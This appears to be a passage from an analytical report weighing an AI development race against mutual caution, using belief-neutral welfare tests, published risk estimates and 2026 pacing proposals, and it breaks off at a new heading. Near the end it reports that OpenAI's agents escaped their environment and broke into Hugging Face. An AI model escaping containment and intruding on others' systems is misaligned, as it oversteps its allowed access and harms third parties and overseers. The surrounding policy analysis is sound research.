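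A planner can also widen the range to allow for error. Suppose each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and q* is 3.75 percent. Estimates of 12 and 30 percent become a range of 4 to 90 percent, and mutual care is still better across the whole range. Estimates of 1 and 3 percent become a range of about 0.3 to 9 percent, so the race no longer passes the test. The factor of three is the planner's judgment, but widening the range shows how large a shared error would have to be to change the result.

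Brunnermeier and colleagues point out that their test can detect losses caused by disagreement even when everyone shares a mistake. For instance, the race in Case 2 would fail the test even if both sides were badly wrong about the danger, because its break-even probability is zero.

### When each side knows something different

The truth can also lie outside the range when nobody has made a mistake, as in Mongin's urn example. In Brandl's example, two people choose between two bets on a race between three horses that seem equally likely to win. The first bet pays each person $1 if horse 1 or horse 2 wins. The second pays each person $1 if horse 3 wins.

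One person then learns privately that horse 1 can't run, and so gives horses 2 and 3 a 50 percent chance each. The other learns privately that horse 2 can't run, and so gives horses 1 and 3 a 50 percent chance each. Both now think the two bets are equally good. But neither horse 1 nor horse 2 can run, so horse 3 is certain to win.

Averaging the two people's beliefs hides this, because both give horse 3 a 50 percent chance and so does every weighted average. If the first bet paid $1.10 instead of $1, the belief-neutral test would rank it above the second under every average, even though the first bet is certain to pay nothing. The test would then give a wrong ranking rather than no ranking.

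Brandl based the example on a similar one about playing cards in Mongin and Pivato's *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty* (2019). Mongin and Pivato call the problem "complementary ignorance". Two AI companies that keep their safety results secret could have the same problem.

Suppose a catastrophe will happen only if two independent safeguards both fail, and each safeguard has a 3 percent chance of failing. Company A discovers that the first safeguard doesn't work, and company B discovers that the second doesn't. Each keeps its result secret and puts the risk of catastrophe at 3 percent, the chance that the other safeguard fails too. Both estimates are below the q* of 3.75 percent, so the race passes the belief-neutral test even though it is certain to end in catastrophe.

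A geometric mean can solve the problem, but only if people report more than their overall estimates. In the horse race, one person gives horse 1 no chance and the other gives horse 2 no chance. The geometric mean multiplies their probabilities, so both horses get zero, which leaves horse 3 with 100 percent. It would also work for the companies if they reported the probability they gave to each safeguard failing. But if each reported only its overall estimate of 3 percent, the geometric mean would be 3 percent as well. No formula could recover the danger from those two numbers, because the companies would report the same numbers if both had simply heard that the risk was 3 percent.

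Defenders of averaging can reply that it was not meant for people with private information. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) argues that averaging is for situations where the private information has become common knowledge, or where the observer can see only people's opinions. Mongin and Pivato answer that almost everyone's beliefs reflect some information that others lack. They would instead distinguish beliefs that let an observer work out what people know, as in the horse race, from beliefs that don't.

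Brandl notes that the problem disappears if people can share what they know and have a common interest in doing so. Both companies want to avoid a catastrophe, but a detailed report on how a safeguard failed might help a rival catch up. They might be more willing to show their results to an inspector they both trusted, who could combine the results without revealing either company's secrets to the other.

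## Do real estimates of the danger settle the verdict?

The belief-neutral test gives a verdict only if every estimate lies on the same side of the break-even probability (q*). The estimates used so far in this report were invented. Real estimates listed in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) range from below 0.01 percent, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. A planner who counted both would almost never get a verdict. Two rivals may have much closer estimates, but the planner still has to know what each is estimating and how large a risk would be worth taking.

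### Surveys of researchers

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They collected the answers in 2023, before a good deal of progress in AI.

One group of 1,321 researchers was asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question set no time limit. The median answer was 5 percent, and 47 percent of the group said at least 10 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the mean as 16.2 percent, more than three times the median, because some people gave very high figures. Among researchers who got other versions of the question, 51 percent said at least 10 percent when it named loss of control as the cause, and 41 percent did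 when it covered only the next 100 years.

Participants also had to divide 100 percent among five outcomes for humanity, assuming that machines would one day outperform people at every task. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" was only 9 percent. That assumption should raise the estimated chance of disaster, so the lower figure probably comes from the wording. AI Impacts acknowledges in its *FAQ* on the survey that answers are sensitive to framing choices that seem unimportant.

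Some critics think the wording pushes the answers up. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because many of them seemed to assume an existential-risk perspective. If other skeptics did the same, the median is too high. AI Impacts compared the demographics of people who did and didn't answer, but this can't show what those who didn't answer believed. The median depends heavily on who answers. When the organizers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, the median was around 50 percent.

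Another question in the survey is closer to the choice between a race and mutual care. Grace and colleagues asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic, assuming that any change affected all projects equally. Of those who answered, 35 percent chose a slower pace, 27 percent the current one and 39 percent a faster one. Many researchers who saw a real chance of extinction therefore didn't want everyone to slow down. That isn't necessarily inconsistent, since they may also have expected large benefits. Opinion may have moved since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. But the two surveys put different questions to different groups, so their results could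 differ even if nobody changed their mind.

### Why forecasters stay apart

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a tournament that compared the forecasts of AI experts with those of superforecasters, people who have done unusually well at predicting events in general. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent. The median AI expert put it at 3 percent, but there were so few experts that the 95 percent confidence interval ran from about 0.5 to 10 percent.

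The Forecasting Research Institute then tested whether people on the two sides would converge if they talked for long enough. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants. The worried group, all of them experts in a relevant field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent. The skeptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Each participant spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project, and each group learned to summarize the other's arguments well, but the two groups barely converged.

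One explanation is that the skeptics know too little about AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 63 percent of the AI experts it surveyed were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals might all seek things like power and resources. Those who knew less about such ideas tended to worry less. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so the correlation doesn't show that reading more would change a skeptic's mind.

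*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) questions the worried experts' estimates instead. The third of tournament participants who were most concerned about AI put the probability of a catastrophe seemingly unrelated to AI at 0.14 percent, while the least concerned third put it at 0.01 percent. This suggests that some people are pessimistic about everything. Superforecasters can learn that they have been too pessimistic by checking many of their predictions against what happened, while experts on catastrophe may never get that feedback. However, superforecasters get feedback mostly on ordinary events.

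At least in public, people who argue about extinction seem to differ in their beliefs rather than their values, as the belief-neutral test assumes. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found that guests with opposing views on existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure.

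### The risk if the race goes ahead

None of these figures is quite q, the chance of a disaster *if the race goes ahead*. A person's overall forecast, u, also covers futures in which the rivals slow down:

u = r × q(race) + (1 − r) × q(care),

where r is the chance that the race goes ahead. Suppose a researcher's overall forecast is 5 percent, and the researcher thinks that a race is as likely as not and that careful development carries a 1 percent risk. The researcher must then put the risk from a race at 9 percent.

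In Case 3, q* was 7.5 percent and mutual care carried no danger. If mutual care does carry some danger, the planner should compare q* with the *extra* risk from racing. For this researcher the extra risk is 8 percentage points, so mutual care is better, although the overall forecast of 5 percent is below q* and so seems to favor the race.

The best available evidence on the extra risk comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions the same group repeatedly. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a round of questions from May and June 2026. The panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period died by the end of it, once assuming slow AI progress by 2030 and once assuming rapid progress.

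| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

By 2100, the gap is 8 points. This is only a rough guide to the harm from racing, because progress might be slow if powerful AI is hard to build, even if developers aren't careful, and a world that reached it late could still be reckless with it. The forecasts also vary a lot around the medians. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that across all their questions, about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

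The definition of a catastrophe matters as much as the condition. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* summarizes a study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But a loss of more than $100 billion was enough to qualify as a catastrophe, so a planner can't compare such figures with a q* calculated for extinction. If each side lost 40 instead of 400 in a Case 3 catastrophe, q* would be 75 percent.

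People inside AI companies have given figures too, usually for different events. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Elon Musk of xAI at 10 to 30 percent. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have criticized giving such numbers. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Altman has said only that the risk is "not zero", and Hassabis only that it is probably not negligible.

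The warnings grew more urgent in September 2026. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, said there was a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, but Chivers (2026) quotes no figure in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

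*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) mentions two higher estimates of the risk of extinction. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50 percent with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Only Williams's figure is an estimate of q, because it assumes that the race goes ahead, so he isn't necessarily more pessimistic than Irving about what will actually happen.

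Modelers can also confuse the two kinds of estimate. Roussel and colleagues base their figure of 15 percent for the risk from racing partly on the finding that 38 to 51 percent of researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. But those researchers weren't assuming a race, and the share of people who give a high estimate is not a probability of disaster. Gan does use conditional estimates, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The risk in that scenario is 75 percent if development goes at full speed and about 40 percent if the government caps the risk each company may take. The difference of about 35 points is more than four times the gap between the panel's two medians for 2100.

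### Does a state have a probability?

If the rivals are the United States and China, the planner needs to know how likely each government thinks a catastrophe is, and governments rarely publish such estimates. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* mentions a speech in which Xi Jinping referred to the risk of losing control of AI, but adds that an outsider can hardly interpret it. China is also listed among the countries that nominated experts to advise on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the United States is not. A planner can't infer from either fact whether a government puts the risk at 1 percent or at 20. The experts gave only technical feedback, and a government can nominate an expert without sharing the expert's opinions.

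A government may not even have a single probability q. Suppose its defense ministry pays for faster development, which makes sense only if q is below 7.5 percent, while its science ministry imposes a costly safety rule that makes sense only if q is above 10 percent. Each ministry acts reasonably on its own estimate, but no single q explains both policies. Harsanyi's theorem fails for a government, as it does for any group whose members differ in both beliefs and tastes.

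In the two-country game, the planner cannot infer how worried a country is from its participation in a race, because a country accelerates against an accelerating rival at any value of q. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies describe a similar incentive, writing that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

A country that accelerates while its rival is careful reveals slightly more. With the payoffs used so far, it accelerates only if it puts q below 6 percent. But if winning were worth 200 more to it than losing, instead of 80, the cutoff would be 15 percent. An observer therefore can't tell a government that thinks disaster is unlikely from one that badly wants to win. The same problem arises with companies, which is why Gan's model can fit one level of research spending to a risk of either 25 or 75 percent.

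Cautious policies are also ambiguous evidence of how much danger a government sees. In June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. It may have feared what the models could do or wanted to keep an advantage over other countries. In September, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that commits them to safety audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. A government could support the accord because it thinks audits are enough, or because it is frightened but unwilling to fall behind.

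Governments may misstate their estimates of the danger to gain an advantage in bargaining. In the version of Case 1 with costly inspections, side 2 was worried enough to pay for all of them, so it would have a reason to hide its fear. If it claimed an estimate of only 3 percent, it could refuse to pay more than 12 of the total cost of 20 and leave 8 to side 1. Another government might exaggerate its fear to persuade its rival to slow down first. Researchers who answer anonymous surveys have less reason to hide or exaggerate their fear, but their answers are only a substitute for what their governments believe.

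### How large a risk would be worth taking?

Estimates of q settle nothing without a value for q*. In Bostrom (2026), *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, AI-driven medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

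(1 − q) × 1,400 > 40,

so q* is about 97 percent. This is the ratio of gain to loss from Case 3 again, since a success adds 1,360 years and a catastrophe takes away the full 1,400.

The threshold looks less startling once the assumptions change. If AI extends life expectancy only to 60 years, it falls to 33 percent. More generally, let E₀ and E₁ be life expectancy without and with AI, and let v₀ and v₁ measure the quality of life in each case. Then

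q* = 1 − (v₀E₀)/(v₁E₁).

Bostrom also considers people who discount the future or dislike risk, though mostly in later models about timing. The table shows the simple model with each of these preferences added separately. With risk aversion, a life of T years counts as T to the power 0.74, which corresponds to a typical value from health economics.

| Assumption | q* if AI extends life expectancy to 1,400 years | q* if it extends it to 60 years |
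|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 33% |
| Life after AI is twice as good | 99% | 67% |
| People are averse to risk | 93% | 26% |
| People discount the future by 3% a year | 44% | 15% |

Discounting has the largest effect because most of the benefit lies centuries away, while a catastrophe would happen now. Economic models of the same choice are also sensitive to their assumptions. Bostrom describes a 2024 model by Jones in which a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value as people get richer. If the AI also lowers mortality, the planner tolerates much more risk.

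These thresholds leave out everyone who has not been born. Bostrom deliberately adopts the viewpoint of existing people, and in a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he says he wouldn't argue that it is the correct one. Suppose that, for every person alive today, future people would live a total of F years, and that AI affects those years only if it causes extinction. Then

q* = 1,360/(1,400 + F).

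If humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years at its present size, F is about 10,000 and q* is 12 percent. If it would last 100,000 years, q* is 1.3 percent. The threshold would be higher if AI also protected future people from other disasters or made their lives better.

### Sooner or later

Both sides still develop AI under mutual care, so choosing between a race and mutual care is different from choosing between AI now and no AI ever. In his later models, Bostrom considers how long to wait while safety research reduces the danger. During that wait, people die who might otherwise have lived to benefit from AI.

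Suppose that a delay of d years would remove all the danger. With 40 years of life left on average and a constant risk of death, a person has a chance of e^(−d/40) of surviving the delay. Everyone starts with an expected 40 years, and those who survive the delay gain another 1,360. Waiting is therefore worth

40 + 1,360e^(−d/40)

years, while launching now is worth 1,400(1 − q). The two are equal when

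q* = (1,360/1,400) × (1 − e^(−d/40)).

The first factor is the 97 percent threshold for launching now instead of never, and the second is the chance of dying during the delay. The threshold for rushing, q*, is therefore always lower than the threshold for building AI at all. In Gan's model, three racing labs got through the takeoff period 51 months sooner than they would have under a common rule. Under Bostrom's assumptions, an average person has about a 10 percent chance of dying in 51 months, so q* is 9.8 percent. If AI extends life expectancy only to 60 years, q* is 3.4 percent. For a one-year delay, the two values are 2.4 and 0.8 percent.

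If the slower path still carries some risk, the race can be somewhat riskier and still break even. With a remaining risk of 2 percent, the thresholds for the 51-month delay become 11.6 percent for lives of 1,400 years and 5.2 percent for lives of 60 years. The median expert on the institute's panel put the risk by 2100 at 2 percent if progress was slow and 10 percent if it was rapid. If those figures described the two paths, the race would be slightly better with the longer lives and worse with the shorter ones. But that calculation assumes the catastrophe kills everyone, while the panel's definition required only a tenth of the population to die.

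The average also hides conflicts between people of different ages, which Bostrom discusses. Someone with 10 years left might not live through a 51-month delay, and would accept a risk of up to 34 percent to avoid it. Someone with 60 years left would accept only 6.5 percent. Age isn't decisive, though. Haggstrom, who is 58, writes in *Full speed ahead* that he finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Even on Bostrom's assumptions, someone with 25 years left has good reason to prefer the delay if they put the danger above about 15 percent.

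Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest once people can study a finished system, so in many of his scenarios the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. In a race, that pause would come when each side had the most to gain from deploying first. A planner who accepts this reasoning should compare the race with mutual care and also, if the rivals could enforce a pause, with fast development followed by one.

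*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the danger of deploying AI against other dangers to humanity and finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even higher risks. If so, a racer may accept more risk than is good for the rest of the world, even when its estimate of q is accurate.

### Where the estimates fall

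The table compares the main thresholds with some published estimates. It treats every estimate as a value of q for a catastrophe that kills everyone, although several describe other events or an unconditional risk.

| Choice | Life expectancy with AI | q* | Estimates below q* | Estimates above q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI now or never | 1,400 years | 97% | Survey median, Amodei, Musk, Irving | Yampolskiy |
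| AI now or never | 60 years | 33% | Survey median, Amodei, Musk | Irving, Yampolskiy |
| AI now or after a safe 51-month delay | 1,400 years | 9.8% | Superforecasters, survey median | Amodei, Musk, Hubinger |
| AI now or after a safe 51-month delay | 60 years | 3.4% | Superforecasters | Survey median, Amodei, Musk, Hubinger |

When the choice is between AI now and no AI at all, the test gives a verdict for many pairs of people. The estimates from Amodei, Musk and the median researcher in the survey are all below 33 percent, so launching is better under each of them, even if it adds only 20 years to people's lives. If the planner also counts Irving's estimate and expects a gain of only 20 years, the test gives no verdict.

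When both people are worried, their estimates settle the verdict on speed. Amodei's and Musk's ranges both start at 10 percent, so the race is worse than the safe delay under either man's estimate. With lives of 1,400 years, q* is 9.8 percent and the margin is tiny, but both men's figures would probably be higher if they assumed a race. The medians from the institute's 2022 tournament lead to the opposite verdict, because the superforecasters' 0.38 percent and the AI experts' 3 percent are both below even the lower threshold of 3.4 percent. That verdict is fragile, since the confidence interval for the experts' median extends to 10 percent.

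The test is inconclusive when one party is worried and the other is not. With a successful launch worth 1,400 years, LeCun's figure of less than 0.01 percent would justify a delay of less than two days, while 10 percent would justify one of more than four years. For any delay between those lengths, the two estimates lie on opposite sides of q*. The adversarial collaboration's estimates of 20 percent and 0.12 percent lie on opposite sides for any delay from about three weeks to nine years. Almost any realistic agreement to slow down would involve a delay within those ranges.

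Giving weight to future people would remove most of these conflicts about speed. A 51-month delay reduces each living person's life expectancy by an average of 137 years. If we also counted a million years of future people's lives for each person alive today, and assumed that only extinction would affect those years, q* would fall to about 0.014 percent. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration and everyone in the table would then be above the threshold, and only LeCun would be below it.

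## What can an analyst say when the test is silent?

Real estimates of the danger often fall on both sides of the break-even probability (q*). The belief-neutral test is then inconclusive, but someone still has to decide what to do.

Brunnermeier and colleagues tell the planner to choose an outcome that is efficient under every reasonable belief, if there is one, and to avoid any outcome that is inefficient under every reasonable belief. Otherwise, the planner should leave the market alone.

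### Leaving things alone

This default is well justified in ordinary markets. A regulator who intervenes without a verdict from the test imposes one belief on people who hold another. If a trade the regulator allowed turns out badly, the regulator can usually change the rules before the next one.

But leaving people alone doesn't always preserve the status quo. In the case of the poisonous pillow, Joe and Bob cut the pillow open if nobody stops them. Brunnermeier and colleagues mention a related theory by Truman Bewley, in which one person considers several probabilities at once and keeps to the status quo unless a new choice is better under all of them. A planner who borrowed this rule, and took the uncut pillow as the status quo, would stop the bet. For AI, the planner would first have to decide what the status quo is, which could be the race that companies are already running or a world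 in which nobody has yet built the dangerous system.

People can also end a delay, but they can't undo a catastrophe. In Case 3, for example, speed is worth 30 to each side, and each would lose 400 in a catastrophe. The optimist puts the probability of catastrophe (q) at 2 percent and the pessimist puts it at 30 percent. Racing is worth 22 more per side than mutual care if the optimist is right and 90 less if the pessimist is right. Suppose the sides could stay careful for a while, learn which estimate was correct and then decide. Waiting would use up 5 of the 30 that speed is worth. They would then race and gain 17 each if q were 2 percent, or stay careful and lose nothing if it were 30 percent.

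Compared with racing at once, waiting leaves each side 5 worse off if the optimist is right and 90 better off if the pessimist is right. A planner would have to be about 95 percent sure of the optimist's estimate to prefer racing at once. The belief-neutral test still can't rank these two options, because waiting is worse under the optimist's belief. It ranks waiting above staying careful permanently, because waiting is better by 17 under the optimist's belief and no worse under the pessimist's.

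The argument for waiting depends on learning something in the meantime. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models they had then. He thinks today's models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two of research on alignment, the work of making AI behave as its developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk.

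### The case for precaution and the case against it

A precautionary planner reverses the default and blocks the race unless it is better than mutual care under every reasonable belief. The two defaults lead to different decisions only when the test is inconclusive.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, took a strict precautionary position in October 2025. Its statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support. AI Safety Newsletter counted over 50,000 signatories. They include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio but, as of that month, no leaders of AI companies, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*

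In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. Even then, it would go as slowly as possible without letting China win.

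Some people inside the companies share part of this worry. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

The case against precaution starts with the people who would die during a delay. Nick Bostrom's calculations center on these deaths, and Amodei feels this personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Such deaths are as irreversible as deaths in a catastrophe, so irreversibility alone doesn't settle which mistake to risk. The planner also has to compare how likely each mistake is and how many people it would kill.

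A country or company that delays can also lose its strategic position. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that its benefits are great, and he thinks it can be built safely. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Marc Andreessen, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Tyler Cowen have made versions of the argument that a rival will press ahead.

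This argument is strongest against a pause by one side alone, which in Case 3 leaves that side 24 worse off without reducing the danger. In a model with three labs, Gan finds that one lab's restraint does some good, but much less than a common rule. When one lab slows to the pace the rule would set, its rivals cut the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 percent, but it would fall to about 6 percent if all three slowed down.

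A precautionary default is therefore easier to defend for a decision that binds both rivals. Even then, the planner needs to say what would end the delay. If the delay ends only when every reasonable belief favors racing, one person who never lowers a high estimate of the risk can block racing forever.

### Making the race safer

Amodei also objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because how people build the technology can change the risk. His point suggests that an analyst who can't rank the race against mutual care could still ask whether there is a better way to run the race.

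Suppose the sides in Case 3 can use a safety test that costs each of them 2. If the race is headed for catastrophe, the test has an 80 percent chance of detecting this, in which case both sides return to mutual care. The test never gives a false alarm.

With probability 1 − q, the race is safe and each side gains 30 compared with mutual care. With probability 0.8q, the test detects the danger and the sides end up with mutual care, so they gain nothing. With probability 0.2q, the test misses the danger and each side loses 370, which is the loss of 400 minus the 30 it gained from speed. After subtracting the cost of the test, a tested race is worth

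30(1 − q) − 370 × 0.2q − 2 = 28 − 104q

more per side than mutual care. An untested race is worth 30 − 400q more. The tested race is therefore better than the untested one if

296q > 2,

or q is above about 0.7 percent.

| q | Untested race compared with mutual care, per side | Tested race compared with mutual care, per side |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | +22 | +25.9 |
| 20% | −50 | +7.2 |
| 30% | −90 | −3.2 |

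With estimates of 2 and 30 percent, the planner still can't rank the tested race against mutual care. But testing is better for each side than not testing under every estimate from 2 to 30 percent. If the test is feasible, the untested race is therefore inefficient even by the Pareto version of the belief-neutral test. The instruction to leave the market alone then no longer applies to the untested race, because the planner should avoid an outcome that is inefficient under every belief.

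Testing can also settle the original disagreement, because it raises the break-even probability for racing from 7.5 to about 27 percent. If the rivals' estimates were 2 and 20 percent, the planner couldn't rank an untested race against mutual care but could approve a tested one. If the estimates were 2 and 30 percent, the planner could approve a tested race if the test caught 85 percent of dangerous races instead of 80.

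These results depend on how accurate the test is and what the sides do after an alarm. If they kept racing, they would lose 2 and gain nothing from the test, so testing would be worse than not testing at every value of q. If the test also gave false alarms in 20 percent of safe races, it would leave the optimist worse off than not testing, and the planner could no longer rank testing above not testing.

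### Agreements with a trigger

The rivals could turn such a test into a conditional agreement, in which both keep racing but promise to slow down if a specified event, the alarm, occurs. The optimist puts the chance of an alarm at 1.6 percent, so it expects that it probably won't have to slow down. The pessimist puts the chance at 24 percent and accepts because the promise may well be needed.

Each side would still want the agreement if it held the other's belief, so their unanimity is not spurious, even though they seem to want the agreement for opposite reasons. Compared with an untested race, the agreement is worth 3.9 to each side under the optimist's belief and 86.8 to each side under the pessimist's. It therefore passes the no-betting test and the stricter all-beliefs test, as well as the belief-neutral test.

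It would be different if the sides added payments that depended on the alarm. Suppose the optimist promised to pay the pessimist 50 after an alarm, and the pessimist promised to pay the optimist 5 if there was none. By their own estimates, the optimist would gain 4.1 from these payments and the pessimist 8.2. But the payments only move value between the sides, so they are a bet like Ann and Bill's on the price of oil. The planner can approve the test without counting those gains.

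The problem is harder if the sides disagree about the test as well as the danger. Suppose side 1 puts q at 2 percent and thinks the test would catch 30 percent of dangerous races. Side 2 puts q at 30 percent and thinks the test would catch 90 percent. The table combines each view of the danger with each view of the test.

| Danger | Share of dangerous races the test catches | Tested race compared with untested race, per side | Tested race compared with mutual care, per side |
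|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% (side 1's full view) | +0.2 | +22.2 |
| 30% | 90% (side 2's full view) | +97.9 | +7.9 |
| 2% | 90% | +4.7 | +26.7 |
| 30% | 30% | +31.3 | −58.7 |

Both sides prefer the tested race to mutual care, and so would a belief-neutral planner who used only weighted averages of their full views. But side 1 accepts the tested race because it thinks the danger is small, and side 2 because it trusts the test. If side 2 is right about the danger and side 1 is right about the test, the tested race is much worse than mutual care. This agreement is spurious, like the one at the end of Case 4, where each side trusted only its own AI and was confident of winning.

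A tested race is better than an untested one in all four rows, so the choice between them doesn't have this problem. An agreement to add a test to a race already under way can therefore be sound, but it may not be sound to agree to give up mutual care because a test is available.

A conditional agreement also has to hold after an alarm. If the test never gives false alarms, an alarm means that racing will end in catastrophe, so neither side wants to accelerate while its rival is careful. But suppose that 12 percent of safe races set off the alarm. The optimist would still be just willing to accept testing beforehand, but an alarm would raise its estimate of the danger from 2 percent to only 12 percent. Accelerating against a careful rival would then be worth 66, compared with 60 for keeping the agreement, so it would be tempted to cheat. An agreement that relies on an unreliable test therefore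 needs some means of enforcement.

Companies have already responded to warnings on their own. In August 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Axios reports that OpenAI then paused some of its frontier-model development. A conditional agreement would have required its rivals to respond too. Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. A rival can't easily check what Anthropic believes, so it would be hard to base an agreement on that condition. The result of a test by an outside evaluator would be easier to verify.

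### The proposals of 2026

In the July 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier", employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but they did not ask anyone to slow down now. Mowshowitz reproduces most of the statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

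People can therefore support this request without agreeing that the race is too fast, as long as they think a slowdown might become necessary and the tools are worth building. In the example, the employees are asking for a way to return both sides to mutual care after an alarm. If those tools reduced each side's payoff by another 2, testing combined with the ability to stop would be worthwhile for any q above about 1.4 percent.

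Amodei's September plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to do this whether or not others followed. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

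Bringing in the evaluators requires the least agreement about the danger, because it doesn't directly slow anyone down. They could also make a later slowdown easier to sustain. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the longer a company can hide new capabilities, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break an agreement. Evaluators who see unreleased models could shorten the time a company can hide them, if they are allowed to report what they find. Limits on progress give up some of the benefits of speed, so the planner has to weigh that loss against the danger the limits remove.

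Amodei's November outline for legislation combines both kinds of measure. It calls for risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and pacing of the frontier in general. Under the speed limit, a new frontier model could not help build the next one for 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks.

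How large would the danger have to be to justify such a wait? In Case 3, a measure that costs each side k and removes a share s of the danger is worthwhile if

q > k/(400s).

If both sides take care, each gives up 30 and they remove all the danger, which gives the same 7.5 percent as before. Suppose racing brings AI forward by 30 months, so each month of speed is worth 1 to each side. The table shows how much of the danger a single wait by both sides would have to remove to be worth the delay.

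| Length of wait | Cost to each side | Share of danger it must remove if q is 2% | Share it must remove if q is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.5 | 6% | 0.4% |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 25% | 1.6% |
| 90 days | 3.0 | 37% | 2.5% |

If a 90-day wait removed half the danger, the optimist and the pessimist could both support it. If it removed a tenth, the optimist would oppose it and the planner would have no verdict. So the analyst needs a view on both q and how much safer a wait would make the next model. Lifland and Amodei seem to disagree about the second question too. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and reads Amodei as implying that a slowdown within one country might be enough.

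### Audits without a speed limit

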